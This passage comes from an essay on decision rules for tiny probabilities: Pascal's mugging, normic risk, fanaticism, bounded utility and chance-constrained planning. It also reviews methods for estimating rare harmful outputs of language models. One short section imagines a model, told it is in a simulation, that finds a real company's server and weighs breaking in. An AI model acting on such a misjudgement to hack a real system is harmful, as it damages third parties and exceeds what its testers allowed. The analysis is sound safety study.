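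Kosonen, citing joint work with the philosopher Tomi Francis, shows that a trader can exploit such an agent. Ticket A wins if all seven of the agent's lottery numbers come up, and ticket B wins if at least five do. Suppose, for example, that the agent counts as knowing that a ticket will lose when its chance of winning is below one in a million.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Value to the agent now |
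|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 1 in 10 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Ticket B | 1 in 5,000 | $10,000 | $2 |

The agent holds B. If five of its numbers come up, a trader will offer to exchange B for A. By then the chance that all seven are right will be 1 in 2,000, so the agent will no longer know that A loses, and it will value A at $50,000 and accept. But now it knows that A is worthless, and it foresees giving up a winning ticket for A. It therefore pays the trader a dollar to cancel the offer, although it could have kept B for free by declining the offer.

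The problem arises because new evidence can destroy knowledge. Kosonen mentions one way to avoid it, the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Under that principle, the agent either doesn't know that A will lose or already knows that B will lose too. It has no reason to pay in either case, but in the second it ignores a 1 in 5,000 chance.

Many philosophers deny that long odds alone let anyone know a lottery ticket will lose. If they are right, the trader's scheme fails, but so does the solution to the St Petersburg game, because the agent can't know that a long run of tails won't happen.

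Treating knowledge as certainty is also dangerous when the stakes are high. Someone who knows what they had for breakfast should not bet their house on it to win a cent. Denying that they still know this once the house is at risk would not help Pascal, because the mugger could raise the stakes until Pascal no longer knew that the mugger was lying.

An artificial agent also can't easily tell which of its beliefs count as knowledge. Only true beliefs do, and a program can't look up which of its confident beliefs are true. The obvious substitute is to count a belief as knowledge when its probability is high enough, but that brings back a probability cutoff.

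### Abnormal outcomes

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022; not Nicholas Smith, who devised truncation) proposes a test that does not use probability. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, although the drive might kill someone. Hardly anyone would get the painkillers by entering a stranger in a "death lottery", in which one marked ticket among a huge number means execution, even if the lottery had enough tickets to be safer than the drive.

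Smith's explanation is that a death on the drive would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver losing consciousness. Drawing the marked ticket would need none, since some ticket has to come up and it might as well be that one. He calls an outcome's degree of abnormality its *normic* risk, with the most normal outcomes at the highest risk. Abnormality, written ab, is a whole number starting at 0 for what is entirely normal, with infinity for the impossible, and it obeys the rule

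ab(X or Y) = the lower of ab(X) and ab(Y)

because explaining either X or Y is enough to explain "X or Y". The agent ignores outcomes whose abnormality, given the act, exceeds a threshold. It rescales the probabilities of the others and maximizes expected utility as usual.

In the death lottery, it is entirely normal for *some* ticket to be drawn. If all the possible draws are equally normal, the rule gives each an abnormality of 0, so the agent can never ignore the possibility of drawing the marked ticket, however many tickets there are.

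The same rule prevents an agent from ignoring a danger just because it has been split into less probable cases. Smith imagines someone who wants to drill into a wall in a district where one house in 10,000 has asbestos, half of it blue and half brown. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, naive discounting counts the danger if the person thinks of it as asbestos, but ignores it if they distinguish the two colors, because each has a probability of only 1 in 20,000. Under the normality rule, distinguishing the colors can't remove the danger, because at least one color must be exactly as normal as asbestos in general. Finer descriptions can still change an option's score, but Smith proves that the scores eventually settle.

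The drawback is that small normic risks never combine into a larger one. In Smith's own example, a damaged roof rests on 20 supports, all of which must hold. If each has a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance of collapse is about 18%. But if each failure would be abnormal, the collapse is just as abnormal as a single failure, and the agent may ignore it. A company running a million delivery vans could likewise ignore the near certainty that one of them will kill somebody.

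Smith leaves this problem open, though he notes that naive discounting does no better, because describing the collapse in enough detail makes every version of it improbable. For the same reason, he thinks it would not help to ignore only outcomes that are both abnormal and improbable. His objection applies to naive discounting but not to tail discounting, which uses the total chance of an outcome at least that bad. An agent that ignored only outcomes that were both abnormal and in the tail would take account of the roof and the marked ticket, and could still ignore the mugger. But it would pay any price for the St Petersburg game, since a long run of tails is as normal as any other sequence.

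Smith's rules constrain the ranking but don't specify how a program should produce it. The designer would have to supply the ranks or trust the agent's own sense of what needs explaining.

### Moonshots and muggings

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers. In Mugger, a stranger asks for pocket change in return for a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord withholding medicine that would save millions of children offers to release it, for the same pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, and thinks people may refuse Mugger but should accept Moonshot.

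A probability cutoff can't explain why people may ignore the spell but not the snow if both are equally unlikely. Kaczmarek argues that snow in Los Angeles fits our picture of the world, while a working spell would force us to abandon that picture. Smith's test might not separate the cases, since Kaczmarek reads it as permitting people to ignore the snow too.

Kaczmarek first tries having the agent ignore any event that would force it to revise its model of the world by more than a certain distance. This goes wrong when the agent is unsure which model to use. Suppose it has three models and ignores any event whose average distance across them exceeds 100.

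| | Model 1 (49% likely) | Model 2 (49% likely) | Model 3 (2% likely) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| Event 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| Event 3 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

The agent ignores events 1 and 3, which its two leading models favor, and treats event 2 as certain.

In the revised version, an event is outlandish if it can happen only in models that the agent scarcely believes, even taken together. None of these three events is outlandish by that test unless 2% belief counts as scarcely believing. Kaczmarek thinks a mugger's promises will always become outlandish if they get big enough, because, as we understand the world, there is a limit to what any one person can do. An ordinary lie can still succeed, since the warlord might keep the medicine.

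I think this captures the difference between the two offers better than the other proposals. But it is still a probability cutoff that someone has to choose, applied to models instead of events. It also makes the agent's safety depend on having the right models. In 1900, for example, a bomb that could destroy a city with a few kilograms of metal would have been outlandish by this test.

### The chance that the model is wrong

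Suppose an agent's model of a chemical plant puts the chance of an explosion at 10⁻¹². Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is really the probability of the explosion if the reasoning behind it is sound. The reasoning might rest on a false theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability of an explosion X is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

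If one such model in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the chance of an explosion is one in a million when the model is flawed, the second term is 10⁻⁹. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, so the calculated figure hardly affects the total. Ord and colleagues applied the idea to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and concluded that its risks were larger than the official estimates.

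An agent with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ would ignore the explosion if it used the calculated probability, but not if it allowed for error in the calculation. It therefore needs to estimate its own fallibility before it can apply a low cutoff, and few ordinary dangers will fall below the cutoff once it has done so. The mugger's case is different because magic would remain almost as incredible even if Pascal's reasons for disbelieving him contained a mistake, so P(X | flawed) is itself tiny. An agent with unbounded utility needs to know how tiny, but it cannot calculate this.

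Razdan proposes that an agent should ignore any hypothesis less likely than a complete failure of its own reasoning, and suggests that the probability of such a failure might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less in a well-designed system. Razdan argues that no evidence could ever make such a hypothesis more likely than failure, because a failure would explain the same evidence.

Razdan's argument works only when a malfunction would predict the evidence about as well as the hypothesis does. Any particular sequence of 40 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻¹², yet an agent that watches the tosses can be almost certain which sequence occurred, because a malfunction could have produced any of a trillion other readings and is unlikely to have produced this one. The proposal also has the perverse effect of making less reliable agents ignore more probable dangers. An agent whose reasoning failed one time in a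 thousand would disregard a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone.

### Measuring rare failures in language models

Testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate. If a system passes n independent trials, a true failure rate of up to about 3/n is compatible with the results at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above 10⁻¹² would take about three trillion trials without a failure.

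*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs without running a model billions of times. Wu and Hilton gave three small models, with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of random text and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token (a word or part of one) next. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would probably not produce the token even once. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, which would still produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times.

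Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate the probability that a model outputs a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then weights the results to correct for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it would naturally be, each occurrence of the token on that input counts as a thousandth of one. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and uses its extreme tail to estimate the probability. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the behaviors that worry people involve long chains of output or actions in the world, and Wu and Hilton studied only single tokens, on inputs whose tokens they drew independently.

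Importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, and then it estimates their probability as exactly zero. An agent that relied on such an estimate would have a cutoff that nobody chose. This can also happen in planners that work by sampling. Wu and Hilton adjusted the zeros using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) introduced a scoring method that can handle zeros without this adjustment. They also built an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the chances of passing each one. For example, six stages with a one in ten chance each give one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the estimator outperformed the strongest rival method on the one-layer and four-layer models and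 nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the rival could score better because its estimates tend to be too high. So the best estimate depends on the stakes, as Clatterbuck argued for the asteroid.

Larger models require a different method. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a small set of queries was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set was to produce one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their worst-query tests, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical method. Their method underestimated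 the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

This is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but a factor of ten is large for a rule with an exact probability threshold. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but someone trying to manipulate an agent will choose inputs that the tests did not include.

### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

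An agent can also misjudge evidence without calculating any probability. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and tells the model it is in a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The model finds a real company's server and has to decide whether to break in.

The model may have no explicit cutoff, but it has to make the kind of judgement that Smith and Kaczmarek would leave to the agent. If a model believes it is in a simulation, finding a real company's server would be abnormal and would need an explanation, such as a configuration mistake. Smith's rule would let the model ignore the possibility that the server is real until the evidence made it normal enough, so the rule's safety would depend on the model reading the evidence correctly. An explicit probability might work better, because even a 1% chance that the server is real is a hundred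 times Buffon's cutoff, and breaking into a real server would be far worse than failing a test. But this helps only if the model doesn't assign a much lower probability, such as one in a billion.

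## What any rule that resists tiny probabilities must give up

A designer can avoid some problems with cutoffs by choosing a better version of the rule. Tail discounting, for example, avoids the partition problem. But any rule under which no prize is large enough to make up for a tiny probability must violate some principle that looks obviously right, whether or not the rule has a cutoff. Expected utility with no upper bound, the main alternative, must violate some of the same principles.

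### A chain of good trades

In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That seems an excellent trade, so the person accepts, and the devil makes another offer. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by a thousandth.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
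|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades the person will almost certainly die that night. But it is hard to say which trade was the mistake, since each one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

An expected utility maximizer that values every year equally never stops trading. An agent that values years the same way but has a cutoff of one in a million accepts 13,808 trades and refuses the next, which would take its chance of success below the cutoff. The cutoff stops the trading much too late to help, because by then the agent has given up a guaranteed year of life for a ticket with a 99.9999% chance of failing.

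Bounded utility stops the trading earlier. Suppose the utility of y years is y/(y + 100), which approaches but never reaches 1. A hundred years are then worth 0.5 and 100,000 years about 0.999. This agent accepts five trades, which leave it with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. It refuses the sixth because a million years are worth less than 0.001 more, which does not make up for the lower chance. Stopping there seems far more sensible, although the agent would also refuse 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years at the same slightly lower chance.

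### Timidity, recklessness and non-transitive preference

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of choice has one of three consequences for such chains. On a *timid* theory, some trade in the chain is not worth making, because at that point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. On a *reckless* theory, any sure payoff is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, which is essentially fanaticism. On a *non-transitive* theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

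If a theory is not timid, then for any ticket there is a better one with a slightly smaller chance of working, and a finite number of such steps can bring the chance as close to zero as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

Their best argument against timidity uses a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes the raffle so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of wins go wrong and save only 999. A second change raises the main prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the number saved when a win goes wrong to 998. After 1,000 changes of this kind, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid at this point ranks the final raffle no higher than the original. If it is transitive, it must therefore rank at least one of the changed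 raffles no higher than the one before it, even though each change is 99 times as likely to multiply the number of lives saved by ten as to reduce it by one.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks we should accept the reckless answer. In his paper *In defence of fanaticism* (2020), he imagines a donor who can either spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible.

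Wilkinson admits that funding the research seems wrong but puts little trust in that reaction. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many saw no difference between an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm and one with no risk. The intuitions of people who treat even 1% as zero are poor evidence about whether 10⁻¹⁶ should count as zero.

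One argument in Wilkinson's paper relies on a principle that *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper, calls Scale Independence: multiplying every value in a choice by the same number should not change the preference. Suppose Pascal would not give up his wallet for any prize with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. By Scale Independence, he would not give up a thousandth of a coin for such a prize either. Any sure gain, however small, then beats any prize at that probability. So somewhere between certainty and 10⁻¹⁶ there must be two neighboring probabilities such that no prize at the lower one, however large, beats any prize at the higher one, however small.

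Tail discounting has this kind of jump, called threshold timidity. Bounded utility avoids it by violating Scale Independence, because larger stakes bring the agent closer to its maximum utility. A designer should find that easier to accept, because people happily bet a dollar on terms they would refuse if their house were at stake.

Wilkinson also objects that an agent that rejects fanaticism lets distant events it cannot affect influence its choices, and that it may make judgments it knows it would reject if it learned more.

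### Barrett's defense of moderation

Barrett answers the chain of trades by making the cutoff vague. No single trade seems to make a worthwhile chance negligible, even though the whole chain does. In the same way, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

This explains why nobody can identify the bad trade, but the agent still stops trading just as late. If chances become negligible at around one in a million, the dying person still ends up with a nearly worthless ticket.

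Barrett acknowledges that an agent that measures gains and losses from what it already has can be led in a circle here, and that vagueness does not prevent this. Suppose an agent using baseline tail discounting, again with a cutoff of one in a million, reaches the 13,809th trade. Its chances of gaining and of losing are both below the cutoff, so it breaks the tie by ordinary expected value and accepts. It now ignores the chance that its new ticket will work, so it will take the original one-year ticket back even if the devil keeps eleven months of that year.

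Barrett's answer about distant events is stronger. Wilkinson's objection relies on separability, but fanatics who respect stochastic dominance cannot fully satisfy that principle either.

The proof, which Barrett adapts from Jeffrey Russell, uses two prospects, Leftie and Rightie, that depend on the same pointer and the same coin. The pointer is equally likely to land left or right. If it lands left, Leftie creates two happy lives. If it lands right, the coin is flipped until it lands heads, and Leftie creates four happy lives if that takes one flip, doubling with each additional flip. Rightie is the same with left and right exchanged. Each prospect gives a 1/2 chance of two lives, a 1/4 chance of four and so on, so they are equally good. Now suppose that Leftie will happen anyway, and the agent can add either a second Leftie or a Rightie.

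| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with a second Leftie | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | … |
| Lives with a Rightie | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 | … |

Adding Rightie gives two more lives at every place in the ranking, although the two prospects were equally good by themselves. Fanatics can still say that they violate separability only in games with no maximum length, while tail discounting violates it in ordinary choices. Barrett replies that the reason for separability is that an agent should ignore what it cannot affect, which applies equally to infinite and finite games. That answers the philosophical objection, but a designer would still care how often an agent's choices depend on distant events.

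### What unbounded utility costs

A fanatical agent can also make judgments that it would reject after learning more. Barrett describes a money pump by Russell and Isaacs that uses two St Petersburg tickets, each with its own coin. One ticket, Minus, pays $2, $4, $8, $16 and so on, and the other, Plus, pays $3, $5, $9, $17 and so on, with each dollar worth one util.

1. The agent holds Minus, and a trader offers to swap it for Plus for a few cents. Plus pays a dollar more for any given number of flips, so the agent accepts.
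2. The coin for Plus lands heads on the third flip, so the ticket is worth $9.
3. The trader offers to swap Plus back for Minus. The expected value of Minus is infinite, so the agent prefers it to $9 and will pay a million dollars for the swap.

The agent now holds the ticket it started with and is a million dollars poorer. It would have accepted the last swap whatever Plus paid. Barrett considers this worse than the money pumps against cutoffs, because the trader can take an unlimited amount.

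The pump requires a game with no maximum length. If the game stopped after 1,000 flips, Minus would be worth about $1,000, and the agent would never pay more than that for it. But this requirement gives an unbounded agent little protection. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, given a weak dominance principle, a reckless agent prefers *any* chance of facing an unlimited game to any finite payoff. Such an agent is therefore vulnerable if it can't rule out that the trader's offer is genuine.

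The same obsession arises with infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilization that is nearly certain it can never achieve infinite value. It could use its resources to build a utopia, but if it is reckless, it is likely to spend nearly all of them on research into infinite value. As the research keeps failing, the civilization grows more certain that success is impossible, but it continues because it is never completely certain.

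Unbounded utility can also enter through uncertainty about what is valuable. Suppose an agent gives some weight to each of several theories of value and combines their utility functions as

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where each weight α is above zero. If all the theories agree that more of some good is better, and one of them puts no ceiling on its value, then u has no ceiling either. A theory with a weight of one in a billion is enough to make the agent reckless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason not to combine theories in this way. A designer who wants a bounded agent would have to cap the combined function or every part of it.

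### Tarsney's argument and his middle position

Many people would want an agent to prefer a substantial sure improvement to any small enough shift in probability, whatever is at stake and however likely the outcomes already are. Tarsney proves that no agent can always do this without cyclic preferences, assuming only that every outcome could be better and that a sure better outcome is preferable to a sure worse one.

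A cutoff of 1/4 keeps the example small. The agent faces four equally likely states, and the numbers are years of happy life.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After trade 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After trade 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After trade 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After trade 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds a year in three states and takes away three years in the fourth. An agent that ignores losses with a probability of 1/4 accepts every trade and ends up where it began.

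Bounded utility and tail discounting never produce cyclic preferences, so they must sometimes give answers people don't want. Suppose an agent with bounded utility thinks humanity will probably survive and have an excellent future. Saving one life would add almost nothing to a world whose utility is already so close to the bound. The agent may therefore prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving the life for certain, just as a fanatic would.

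*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) defends Constrained Permissivism. On this view, rationality rules out full fanaticism because of money pumps like Russell and Isaacs's, and complete resistance to small shifts in probability because of the cycles, but permits a wide range of attitudes in between. An agent may maximize any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes higher utility. It may also leave some prospects unranked, provided that it never settles on a plan that another available plan stochastically dominates. For example, it could maximize expected value until it meets a prospect whose expected value is infinite.

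Tarsney also has to answer what he considers the most compelling argument for fanaticism. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, and in each a different group of a million happy people comes to exist. Each person then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing. If all the groups are moved into the same state, with nobody added in the others, each person's chance stays the same. So if only individuals' chances matter, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion extra people is as good as a million extra people for certain. Using more states makes the probability as small as one likes.

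In Tarsney's counterexample, a doomed Earth can build one of two spacecraft to carry a few survivors to another star. Each design works only if a different theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. Under the first theory, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations, while under the second, humanity is probably alone. The choice of design doesn't affect any individual's chances, yet it seems reasonable to choose the one that works under the second theory, so that intelligent life probably survives somewhere whichever theory is true. The same concern for the overall result makes people resist fanaticism.

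### Bounded utility close to its limits

An agent that maximizes bounded utility satisfies Independence and Continuity, so money pumps that exploit violations of those axioms do not work against it. It can also resist Pascal's mugger. Suppose Pascal's wallet is worth one util to him, and the most anyone could add to his utility is a billion utils. A promise with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is then worth at most a ten-millionth of a util, so he keeps his wallet. No promise could persuade him to hand it over unless its probability were above one in a billion.

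Bounded utility functions cause problems near their ceiling and floor. Suppose an agent gives n deaths a utility of −n/(n + 1,000,000), which never falls below −1. It must choose between a certain 100 million deaths and a gamble with a 1% chance of no deaths and a 99% chance of a billion. The certain loss has a utility of about −0.990 and the gamble about −0.989, so the agent gambles, even though the expected number of deaths is almost ten times as high. At 100 million deaths, utility is already so close to the floor that another 900 million barely lower it. Lowering the floor only moves this problem to larger disasters.

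A similar problem arises with gains. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion happy years would bring a person extremely close to the ceiling. The agent faces a fair coin flip that gives those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. It would refuse to swap this for a flip that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

Bounded utility can even favor a tiny chance of a small benefit. In Barrett's example, the agent is almost certain that the world contains ten billion happy lives, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that it contains only one. The agent can either add 10⁶⁰ lives if the world contains ten billion, or add one life if it contains only one. If ten billion lives bring utility close enough to its upper bound, the agent chooses the second option.

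The economist Graciela Chichilnisky objects to the continuity axioms themselves. An agent that satisfies Continuity and prefers a cent to nothing must accept some small enough risk of death for that cent. Chichilnisky proved that a stronger continuity axiom, which Kenneth Arrow used, makes an agent insensitive to catastrophes as they become vanishingly rare. She replaces that axiom and adds to expected utility a term that responds to extreme outcomes, however rare.

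This insensitivity is much milder than a cutoff's. If a cent is worth 0.01 utils and death is worth minus ten million, a maximizer will accept at most a one-in-a-billion risk of death to gain the cent. An agent with a cutoff of one in a million will accept a risk hundreds of times as large for the same cent. Chichilnisky's remedy could also bring back the original problem. If the extra term put a fixed weight on the worst possible outcome, a disaster with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would get the same extra weight as one with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

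### The rules compared

The table applies the same tests to each rule. "Ignores background" means that the agent's choices do not depend on things it cannot affect.

| Rule | Refuses the mugger | Avoids cycles | Respects stochastic dominance | Satisfies Independence | Ignores background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded expected value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for finite expected values | Yes, except in infinite games |
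| Bounded utility | Yes, if the ceiling is low enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naive discounting | Yes, below the cutoff | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tail discounting | Yes, unless something as good is already likely enough | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Baseline tail discounting | Yes, below the cutoff | Only with a fixed baseline | No | No | Yes |
| Quantile discounting | Yes, below the cutoff | No | Yes | No | No |

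Of the rules that can refuse the mugger, only bounded utility passes the next three tests. It fails the last test, which is serious for an agent meant to care about every life equally, because the value the agent puts on saving someone depends on how many other people are doing well. The failure matters less for an agent with a narrow task, such as running a plant, where there is a natural limit on how well or badly things can go.

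### Background uncertainty

The choice between these rules matters less in practice for an agent that respects stochastic dominance. Tarsney argues in the 2026 book that such an agent must often choose as if it were maximizing expected value, because it does not know how much good or bad the world contains apart from its own choices.

The table of happy lives from Barrett shows how this can happen. Between zero and four lives existed anyway, and a 1/5 chance of 1,000 more gave a better spread of totals than one extra life for certain. Tarsney's result does not require the gamble to pay off in exactly the state where the fewest lives exist. A sure gain of s raises the chance of reaching any given total only slightly if the possible totals are widely spread. A long shot with probability p can raise every one of these chances by more. Roughly, the long shot dominates when its prize is vast and

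p > s / R

where R is the width of the middle half of the possible totals. The result also requires extreme totals to be likely enough, and it assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of everyone's lives.

Tarsney estimates that uncertainty about past lives on Earth alone makes R at least billions of human lives. If R is one billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of an astronomically good result is about as good as saving one life for certain. Charities can save a life for about $3,500, and Tarsney thinks that spending the same amount on reducing the risk of human extinction is probably the dominant option. If so, tail discounting and bounded utility would both require a donor to spend the money on reducing extinction risk.

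For any given R, the requirement does not apply when probabilities are small enough. For example, there is a tiny chance that you are carrying a new disease that could end humanity. With enough future lives at stake, maximizing expected value might require you to wear protective equipment every day, but stochastic dominance probably does not.

Pascal's mugging is close to this limit. Suppose the agent cares about everyone's happy days equally, and R is a billion lives of 70 years, or about 2.6 × 10¹³ days. The agent must then give up one happy day for the mugger's promise only if the promise has a probability above about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Pascal gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is about 400 times too small, so the agent may keep its wallet. But past animals greatly outnumber past humans, and if counting them made R 400 times as large, every rule that respects stochastic dominance would require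 the agent to pay.

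## Chance constraints in planning and control

Engineers who build planners for robots, aircraft and spacecraft can't avoid tiny probabilities, because there is always some chance of a gust strong enough to push a vehicle into an obstacle. Their usual answer is a chance constraint. The designer names a failure and sets an upper limit Δ on its probability, and the planner then solves

minimize expected cost, subject to P(failure) ≤ Δ

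The planner usually minimizes something like time or fuel, and leaves out the damage a failure would do. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small automated aircraft flying a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford past a storm whose position is uncertain. The shortest route runs along the edge of the storm, and no route is perfectly safe. The passenger therefore accepts a one-in-a-million chance of entering the storm or a no-fly zone, and the planner looks for the best flight within that limit.

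Charnes and Cooper introduced the method for industrial planning in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) gives conditions under which such a problem is equivalent to an ordinary one with no random quantities. For example, if a robot's position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm, "have at most a 1% chance of hitting the wall" becomes "aim to stay at least 47 cm from the wall".

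### A limit on each step or on the whole plan

A limit on the chance of failure can apply to each step of a plan or to the plan as a whole. For a racing car, a per-step limit restricts the chance of hitting a wall at each instant, while a joint limit restricts the chance of hitting one anywhere between start and finish. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, note that per-step limits are easier to compute but a joint limit is closer to what an operator wants. If each of 100 independent steps carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

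Planners commonly enforce a joint limit by dividing it among the steps as a risk budget. The division rests on Boole's inequality. For any two failures F₁ and F₂,

P(F₁ or F₂) = P(F₁) + P(F₂) − P(both) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂)

Adding further steps one at a time gives

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

If the planner limits the risk at each step k to δₖ, and the limits add up to no more than Δ, the risk of the whole plan stays within Δ, even if the steps aren't independent. Splitting 1% equally over 100 steps allows 0.01% per step.

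The price is caution. If a gust that pushes a vehicle out of its lane keeps it there for ten steps, the sum counts one accident ten times. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, show how quickly this becomes restrictive. To guarantee a probability S of getting through N steps safely, each step needs a safety of at least

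(N − 1)/N + S/N

For a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, that is 99.99% per step.

### Spending the budget where it helps

An equal split also wastes risk. A car on a wide straight may use hardly any of its allowance, while the same allowance forces it to take a tight corner far from the inside wall. Ono and Williams's algorithm, iterative risk allocation, moves the unused risk to where it is worth most:

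1. Divide Δ equally among the constraints, where each constraint is one wall at one step.
2. Convert each share into a safety margin and find the cheapest plan that respects all the margins.
3. Find the constraints where the plan stays clear of the margin, and lower their shares toward the risk the plan actually runs there.
4. Divide the recovered risk equally among the constraints where the plan is pressed against its margin.
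5. Solve again, and stop when the cost no longer improves.

The objective never gets worse from one round to the next, because the old plan still satisfies the new margins. Suppose a 1% budget covers 100 steps, only one of them at a corner, and the position error is again 20 cm. An equal split keeps the car 74 cm from the wall at the corner. If the other 99 steps need only 0.001% each, the corner can have 0.9%, and the margin there shrinks to 47 cm.

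Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on 237 randomly generated problems with a 5% limit on the probability of failure. The plans failed 3.78% of the time on average and took a third of a second to compute. An older, more conservative method failed less than 0.001% of the time, but the objective its plans were meant to minimize was almost four times as high. A third method, which samples possible disturbances, found plans with an objective nearly as low as the algorithm's but took 212 seconds. More recent controllers can reallocate the risk while the system is running, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

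### When the agent is unsure of its own state

A robot in fog doesn't know exactly where it is, so it plans from a belief state, a probability distribution over the situations it might be in. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, introduced a search algorithm for this case, called RAO*. It builds a tree in which actions alternate with the observations that might follow them, and uses the tree to track execution risk, the probability of failing from the current point onward. For a belief state b, this is

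er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ P(o) × er(bₒ)

where r(b) is the chance that the agent has already failed, P(o) is the chance of observation o if it hasn't, and bₒ is its belief after that observation.

RAO* also uses an estimate of future risk that is never too high. If an action breaks the limit even on this estimate, the algorithm discards it without exploring further. Suppose the limit is 1%, and an action carries an immediate risk of 0.4% and then a 10% chance of running into fog. If the safest way through the fog carries at least an 8% risk, the total is at least 0.4% + 0.996 × 0.1 × 8%, or about 1.2%, so RAO* discards the action. RAO* can still keep an action whose risk in an unlikely branch is far above the limit. If the risk in the fog were 6%, for example, the total would be just under 1%.

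Unlike a probability cutoff, which removes possibilities that are too improbable, this kind of pruning removes actions that are too risky. But because the risk estimate is optimistic, the policy can exceed the risk limit if the search stops early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) describes a case in which RAO* stops before exploring one state and counts the risk from that state as zero, which has the same effect on the plan as ignoring it. RAO* can then return a policy with a 75% chance of failure when the limit is 67%.

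### How a chance constraint differs from a cutoff

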